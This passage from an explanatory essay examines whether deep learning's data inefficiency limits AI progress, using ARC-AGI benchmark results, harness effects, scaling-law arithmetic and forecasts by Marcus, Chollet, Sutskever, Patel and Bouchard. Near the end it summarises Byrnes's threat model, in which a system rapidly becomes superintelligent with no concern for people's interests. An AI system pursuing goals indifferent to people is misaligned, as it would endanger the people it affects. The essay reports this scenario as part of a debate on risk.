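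A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must then apply that rule to a new grid and get every cell right. Here is a pair that follows the rule of a real ARC puzzle, with # for a coloured cell:

```
Input       Output

# . #       # . # . . . # . #
. # .       . # . . . . . # .
. . .       . . . . . . . . .
            . . . # . # . . .
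            . . . . # . . . .
            . . . . . . . . .
            . . . . . . . . .
            . . . . . . . . .
            . . . . . . . . .
```

The output is made of nine blocks, one for each cell of the input. A block is a copy of the whole input if its cell is coloured, and blank if not. Most people see the rule after two or three example pairs. A network that was never trained on pictures made of copies of themselves has to find it among a vast number of other rules that fit.

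### The first two sets of puzzles

Language models hardly improved on ARC for four years, although they grew enormously. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), gives scores of 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. Even GPT-4.5, a much larger model, reached about 10 percent, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, while people consistently scored above 95. At that point the results were good evidence for the critics' view, because models trained on more text than any person has read could not work out rules that a child could.

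In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored 75.7 percent on ARC, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", but noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the original format, but its rules are harder to find and often have to be combined. o3 scored 3 percent on the new puzzles, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By December 2025 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 percent, and a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54 percent, according to ARC Prize (2025). ARC Prize's list of results shows 92.5 percent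 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8 percent for GPT-6.2 in November. The same models scored 97.5 and 98.5 percent on the original puzzles.

Those are large commercial models, but the puzzles no longer require the largest models. The foundation also runs a contest in which programs must work offline on limited hardware and the winners must publish their code. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 contest was 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in results the foundation released on 4 December 2026, four teams passed the 85 percent target, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent.

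### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial and error what the shapes are, what the actions do, and how to win.

This is close to what Lake and colleagues wanted from Frostbite, because it scores how quickly a player learns. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the foundation compares how many actions a program and a first-time human player need for each level. A program scores 100 percent only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, and it gets little credit for a level that takes it many times as many actions.

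In the first results, in March, the best model scored 0.51 percent. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were still below 1 percent in May. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation found the same few kinds of error throughout 160 of their games. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in early July, and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent two weeks later.

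On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that it needed about half as many moves per level on average.

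### Why one model has two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model keeps between turns. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider's adapter also preserves the hidden reasoning behind the model's earlier moves, and it compresses a long history instead of dropping it.

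Working in the standard harness is a little like playing an unfamiliar game with no memory except a notepad. A player who forgets to write down that the blue square opens the door has to discover it again, which uses extra actions. Scores therefore depend partly on how well a model takes notes.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 38.3 percent when the model could keep its reasoning and compress its history. The word "tripled" fits a starting score of 13.3 percent, which Zeng and colleagues give for the same model on the public games. News reports instead compared the new score with the official 7.8 percent, which would make the increase fivefold, so the 7.8 percent probably comes from a different set of games.

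The effect is just as large in the newest models. These are the scores on the games that the foundation keeps back, from ARC Prize and Faisal:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The ranking depends on the harness as well. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads in the standard one and comes third in the other.

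TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one that counts. That is right for comparing a model with earlier models in the same harness, but it seems wrong for comparing models with people. The people in the foundation's tests could remember what they had been thinking a minute before, and the adapter, which contains nothing about the games, gives the model roughly the same advantage. TNW's own figures also show how much memory matters, since GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

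Chollet accepts the adapter for a similar reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can use, provided the company reports them and their cost.

Zeng and colleagues' harness would not count under that rule. It has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With two Anthropic models, it scored 99 percent on the public games. The team didn't change the models' weights, so the models could already write and test such rules. But they did not do so routinely until the researchers supplied the procedure, as Zhou and colleagues had for SCAN.

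### New rules, or priors bought in advance?

These scores have two possible explanations. Machines may now be able to do what the critics said they could not, which is to infer an unfamiliar rule from little evidence and use it. Or their developers may have trained them on so many similar puzzles and games that little was left to infer. In Chollet's terms, the models would then have started with larger priors without becoming more efficient.

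For the puzzles, good evidence supports the second reading. The winners of the 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles in training to reach 24 percent. A Fast Company article, quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, calls this tactic "preemptive brute forcing", meaning an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. The foundation also gave a Gemini model puzzles as grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, and in its reasoning the model matched the numbers to the correct ARC colours. Its training data must have included a lot of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that the reasoning of leading models was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage".

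A model that had learned a general way to infer rules from the puzzles should also do reasonably well at the games. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The harness accounts for only part of that gap, since the same model scored just 38 percent on the games with its memory restored. Smaller models still show the pattern. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7 percent on the puzzles and 2.6 percent on the games. This looks like what Chollet warned about, skill that comes from extensive training on a task rather than from an ability to generalize.

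The later results on the games are harder to explain this way. A developer can train a model on thousands of invented games, and presumably some have. But the foundation keeps the test games hidden, and each has its own rules. A player familiar with games in general might know to look for doors and keys, but wouldn't know that in this game the third button turns the hub and the yellow bar gets longer. A model has to learn that by acting, and GPT-6 Astra did so in fewer actions than most people.

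The foundation also published some of the notes the model wrote while playing. The model recorded the rules of each game in its own shorthand, with the position of each part and the effect of each control, and used these notes to plan its moves. The notes come close to showing the sense of understanding that Lake and colleagues cared about, a reusable model of what produces the observations. They are also much more direct evidence than the score, because readers can check the rules against the game.

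Marcus read the notes as support for his side. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world, as he had urged for years. He adds that nobody outside the company knows how robust this ability is or how the system works. He has a point about the symbols, since in 2018 he had asked for systems that combine networks with explicit rules. But he had expected engineers to join a symbolic program to the network. If the network writes the symbols itself, as the notes suggest, then it learned to do so through training, which he had thought impossible.

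Results from very small networks help show how much the priors matter. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, has no pretraining and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It gets between 20 and 34 percent of the original ARC puzzles right, according to ARC Prize. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on the roughly 1,000 public puzzles, without their hidden answers. It scored 44 percent, more than four times GPT-4.5's score.

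So a network can infer a fair number of new rules from very little data, and huge amounts of text are neither necessary nor sufficient for doing so. But Vakde's network got only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The systems that do well there have had far more training, and he considers the benchmark unsolved if the amount of data they used is taken into account. Networks with little training are improving too. Faisal reports that a network of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, has since reached 35.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

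The two readings conflict less than they first appear to. People also combine good priors with fast learning, and the number of actions in a game measures only the data needed for one new task. It excludes everything the model saw in training, just as the Frostbite comparison excluded what the gamer learned in childhood. The newest models learn these games at least as efficiently as people do when only actions are counted. Chollet's formula lowers a score for both priors and experience, but nobody can calculate that score for these models because the companies do not publish what went into them.

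### Chollet's present view

Chollet has changed his mind about some of this. In the abstract of his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization" and credited progress after 2024 to methods that let a model adapt while working on a problem (Chollet, 2025). The later results fit that view fairly well, since reasoning and memory during the game made much of the difference. They fit less well with his expectation that ARC-AGI-3 would be harder and more expensive to beat than its predecessor, because models did so in about five months.

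His foundation called GPT-6 Astra's result a step change, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the foundation as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. The foundation declined to call the model a general intelligence. By its definition, that would require the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. Knoop said there was not yet enough evidence.

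The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether a system can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones, a gap that the organizers think remains. This is a different criticism from the one about data, but early scores could still help settle the older question. Models trained before anyone had seen ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3 scored close to zero on each at first, and a high score at the launch of ARC-AGI-4 would be hard to attribute to practice on similar tasks.

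## Did the need for data set a limit on progress?

The critics concluded their argument by predicting that deep learning alone would soon reach a limit, and similar predictions followed for years. The forecasters expected different things to stop, though people tend to group their forecasts together as predictions of a "wall".

### What each forecast would have counted as a limit

Chollet's December 2017 remark about diminishing returns, which Marcus placed at the head of his 2018 paper, was the narrowest claim. It would be correct if vision, speech and similar fields improved more slowly from then on. Some slowing was almost inevitable, because once a system labels 95 percent of its test images correctly, no later system can gain more than 5 percentage points. The remark did not apply to tasks that deep learning had yet to transform, such as writing and mathematics.

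Marcus's own "wall" was broader, and he did not define it. He did list challenges that he thought would push AI beyond learning from large labelled data sets. One was to build a system that could watch any video and answer open questions about it, such as what the main character wants. Other challenges were to answer school science questions that require inference, and to learn one game in a way that improves play at the next. He also proposed that robots build tents or IKEA shelves from instructions, without a vast amount of trial and error. If deep learning alone had reached a wall, systems built on it should have stayed poor at these tasks. Marcus also hoped that AI would one day automate scientific discovery, and feared that the field would get stuck before then.

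Marcus was more specific in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found in 2020 that the error of language models falls predictably as the models and their training data grow. Marcus replied that they had measured word prediction rather than comprehension, and that such regularities can end, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He reported that larger models had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A limit in this sense means that bigger models become more fluent but no better at reasoning and no more truthful.

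He also cited a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack, which generates a new dungeon for each game, so nobody can memorize it. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one.

Ilya Sutskever's forecast carried special weight because he had done much to promote scaling, as a co-author of the 2012 ImageNet paper and a co-founder of OpenAI. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, according to *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*. A month later he told a conference in Vancouver that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end", as Dastin reported in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024). He said that computing power was growing but data were not, "because we have but one internet". Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns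 former OpenAI chief scientist* described him as arguing that the field had reached "peak data".

Sutskever's claim was about one resource, the text on the internet, and one method of using it, pretraining. In a transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead*, he mentioned three things that might come next: agents, data generated by models, and more computation while a model works on an answer. He also said that superintelligent machines were obviously coming. Marcus and Sutskever both thought that pretraining was nearing its limits, but only Marcus took this as a reason to look beyond neural networks.

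### What happened by the end of 2026

Pretraining continued after the talk, and training sets kept growing. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released the same month, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and its larger 2026 model, V4, on 33 trillion. These totals don't show how much of the added text came from people rather than other models, so they don't refute the claim that human text is running out.

The larger change was in what companies did after pretraining. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that by November 2025 companies were using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he was relying on what people said on Twitter. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Patel describes this as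 a way of manufacturing data. It works only if the model sometimes succeeds by itself and the checker can recognise a success. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions unusually well, so in those fields a company can turn computing power into new training data.

Mathematics is also where the forecasts have been least accurate. In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard asked in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* why language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, despite having written trillions of tokens. Six months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

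On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) that an internal model had found the argument. The model can't have copied the solution from its training data, because nobody knew it. This result is hard to reconcile with a general limit on reasoning of the kind Marcus described in 2022.

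The record on driving is more mixed. Marcus had warned that tens of billions of dollars of investment in scaling might be wasted if it did not produce safe driverless cars. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. But in the same month California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. These errors resemble Marcus's 2022 example of a Tesla that failed to recognise a person standing in the road with a stop sign.

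Robots are still a long way from passing Marcus's furniture test. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2026 that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations had not been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended work with one. Programs can't check whether a robot has tidied a kitchen as easily as they can check a proof, and attempts in the real world are slow. If Patel is right that inefficient learning holds robots back, the need for data has limited progress in robotics so far.

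Patel also thinks data explain most of the recent progress elsewhere. His evidence is a report by the research group Epoch that models with downloadable weights lag only four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can collect training data by querying a rival's model, but can't discover its training methods that way. He argues that catching up would have taken longer if methods had mattered most. This is suggestive, although methods also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs.

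### Marcus's view of his record

Marcus believes events have proved him right. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he "would absolutely raise the same concerns". Late in 2024 he told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in his 2022 essay and that everybody had dismissed him. He said the companies with the biggest training runs had since not got the results they expected.

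Chollet had already used the phrase in the remark that Marcus quoted in 2018. But Marcus did say publicly, more than two years before Sutskever, that more data and larger models would not be enough. He was right that companies would need something besides larger pretraining runs.

Marcus was less right about what they would need. In the same interview he said that generative AI doesn't work for everyday formal reasoning or for the kind that chess requires, and he again recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs. Companies mostly trained the same kind of network further and gave it more time to reason before answering. Symbolic proof checkers did confirm the solution to the invariant subspace problem, and Marcus could fairly call that a hybrid system, as he did with the notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote in its games. But a neural network found the argument, and in 2018 he had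 said that such networks were not suited to open-ended inference.

### Can a larger network make up for less data?

A larger network might compensate for scarce data. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models need less data to reach the same performance. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts the largest current models at roughly 5 trillion weights. Some people therefore suggest that a network about 20 times larger would learn as efficiently as a person.

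One can test this idea with a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla formula after the model that came with it:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

This has the same form as the formula Frank fitted to small models, with a term added for size. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data. The second term is the extra error from having only *N* weights, and the third is the extra error from having only *D* training tokens. *A* and *B* are fitted constants.

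The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. Suppose a company has divided a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the best possible way. If it now makes the network 1 percent larger and uses 1 percent less data, the size term falls by about 0.34 percent and the data term rises by about 0.28 percent. At the best division these two changes must cancel out, since otherwise the company could still lower the error by moving in one direction or the other. Therefore

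0.34 × (size term) = 0.28 × (data term)

and the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the data term. If the data term is 0.100, the size term is 0.082 and together they come to 0.182.

An infinitely large network would have no size term at all. It could therefore reach the same total error with a data term of 0.182, which is 1.82 times as high as before. The data term changes only slowly with *D*, so this allows a large cut in data:

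(1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

The same method gives the savings for networks of finite size:

| Increase in weights | Reduction in data | Increase in computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 20 times (about the size of the brain) | 4.5 times | 4.4 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 17 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times | 137 times |
| Infinite | 8.5 times | Infinite |

A language model reads at least 100,000 times as many words as a twenty-year-old has encountered. Dividing that by 8.5 still leaves a factor of nearly 12,000. Dwarkesh Patel, who makes this argument and rounds 8.5 to ten, concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

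One weakness of the calculation is that it assumes the best division of computation between network size and data. Companies often train smaller networks on more text than that, because small networks are cheaper to run. If a network had a tenth of the ideal number of weights and ten times the ideal amount of data, then by the same formula, unlimited size would cut the data it needs about 200-fold. That is a much larger reduction, but still too small to close the gap.

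The formula also describes only one way of training. DeepMind fitted it to transformers with up to about 16 billion weights, which mostly read each piece of text once. Nobody knows whether it holds for a network with 100 trillion weights trained on a few hundred million words, which would be the closest equivalent to a person. Two models with the same average error can also have different abilities. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that larger versions of current models would learn as efficiently as people, but it can't show what another design or training method might do.

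### Getting more from the same data

Repeating the same text helps for about four passes. Zitong Yang and colleagues (2025) got more out of a fixed collection of text with a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They searched the collection for pairs of related documents and trained a model to write the second document from the first, which requires it to work out what the two have in common. They then had this model write new documents based on the whole collection and added them to the training data. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns how words within a document go together but mostly not how documents relate to each other, so the new documents carry information it would have missed.

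They tested the method on models with 3 and 6 billion weights and up to a trillion training tokens. It did better than repeating the original text. At best, it gave about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much original text.

A program can also practise inside a model of its surroundings. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced in 2025, learned to simulate the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play, then improved by playing in its own simulation. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of decisions, and Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it without playing the real game during training. Earlier programs that learned from 100 times as much data did worse.

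Both methods save data by using more computation, which is also limited. Bouchard cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as companies already have would take five times the world's annual electricity generation. This assumes that the method stays as inefficient as it is now. A model that works for hours on a problem may learn nothing until it receives a score at the end. In Patel's interview, Sutskever describes one remedy, a "value function" that estimates how well an attempt is going while it is still under way. A chess player who loses a piece similarly knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

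### Why inefficient learning can still pay

Dwarkesh Patel accepts that models learn very inefficiently but argues that this hardly matters for many jobs. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, because they could work on only one project at a time and would soon retire. But a company can train a model once and run it in billions of sessions.

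Suppose a company spends $1 billion teaching a model a skill, and customers use the skill 10 billion times. The training costs 10 cents per use. If the model could learn from a hundredth of the data at a hundredth of the cost, the company would save less than 10 cents per use, which matters little if each use replaces an hour of someone's work. The argument is strongest for common tasks, because the same training would cost $1 million per use if customers used the skill only 1,000 times.

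Bouchard objects that for many skills the data don't exist. Psychotherapy sessions and many business negotiations are private, so there are hardly any recordings of them. A factory may have a machine that appears in no video. Jobs also change, and a model that needs thousands of examples of each change will always be behind.

Bouchard cites AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after, by Bouchard's figure, 60,000 years of play against itself. Someone who played for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar had more than 2,500 times as much. Some leading players suspect that AlphaStar stopped rising in the rankings because it kept facing the same few opponents, who learned how to beat it while it could not learn from them. In-context learning partly answers this objection, since a current model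 can learn about an unfamiliar machine from its manual. But it does so unreliably, and does not retain what it learned after the session ends.

Patel limits the argument in a similar way. He thinks that many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems very different from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in June 2026. According to him, AI companies plan to deal with this by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. He leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could do that.

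Sutskever gave the main reason to doubt that easily made copies are enough. In the November 2025 interview he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considered more fundamental than any shortage of data. He described a model that fixes a programming error by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He compared such models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorized every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and both Sutskever and Patel expected this student to have the better career.

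Sutskever doubts that evolution can explain the difference. It may have given people excellent vision and movement, he says, but nobody's distant ancestors needed mathematics or programming. If people learn these reliably too, they probably have a better general method of learning. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because evolving for language, planning and handling objects may have given the brain assumptions that also help with mathematics. Models have improved since the interview. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, which is some evidence of better generalization, although learning a game is much simpler than learning a job.

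### Opposite conclusions about risk and timing

People who agree that current methods learn far less efficiently than the brain have drawn opposite conclusions about future progress. Steven Byrnes expects someone to find a much better algorithm. He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could then train a system with human-level intelligence from scratch. He bases this guess mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and partly on how little data it needs.

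If Byrnes is right, progress could be sudden and hard to see coming. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a scenario in which a small team with very little computing power goes from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one within days, weeks or perhaps months. The system in this scenario has no concern for people's interests unless researchers have made a technical breakthrough first. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025), he puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent. He also expects language models to plateau, so a slowdown in their progress would not reassure him.

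Bouchard takes the same inefficiency to mean that general AI is far away. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard lists data efficiency as one of six problems, along with hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, generalization and reliability. Nobody knows how to solve them, so Bouchard considers it impossible to say whether general AI is 30 years away or 120. Yet Bouchard also puts the chance of it arriving before the end of 2034 at well under 1 in 5,000. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can tell when a research problem will be solved, nobody has good grounds to be nearly certain that it will take more than nine years.

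We can infer little about the limits on progress from deep learning's inefficient use of data alone, as Sutskever's interview shows. He regards human learning as proof that a better method is possible, and his company is looking for one. Bouchard's *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) welcomes Sutskever's statement that another hundredfold increase in scale would not transform AI, and treats it as evidence against general AI in the near future. Both think that progress now depends on research, but they disagree about how soon it will succeed.

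A third view is that no major ingredient is missing. On this view, most of the gap comes from people's earlier experience, their larger brains and companies' commercial reasons for using more data. Known methods, such as practice in a simulated world and better use of old data, would close much of the rest. These methods usually need more computation, so training a general AI would still take a large data centre, which governments can find and regulate much more easily than a gaming computer. AI could also replace many workers while still learning far less efficiently than they do. The weakness of this view is that nobody has yet made these methods work together in anything as varied as ordinary life.

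Byrnes expects a future method to need much less data and much less computation at once, whereas on the third view most savings in data will require extra computation. Dreamer 4 and synthetic bootstrapped pretraining fit the third view. Lee and colleagues saved both data and computation by training on simple grids of cells, but this made learning only about one and a half times as fast, a far smaller gain than Byrnes forecasts.
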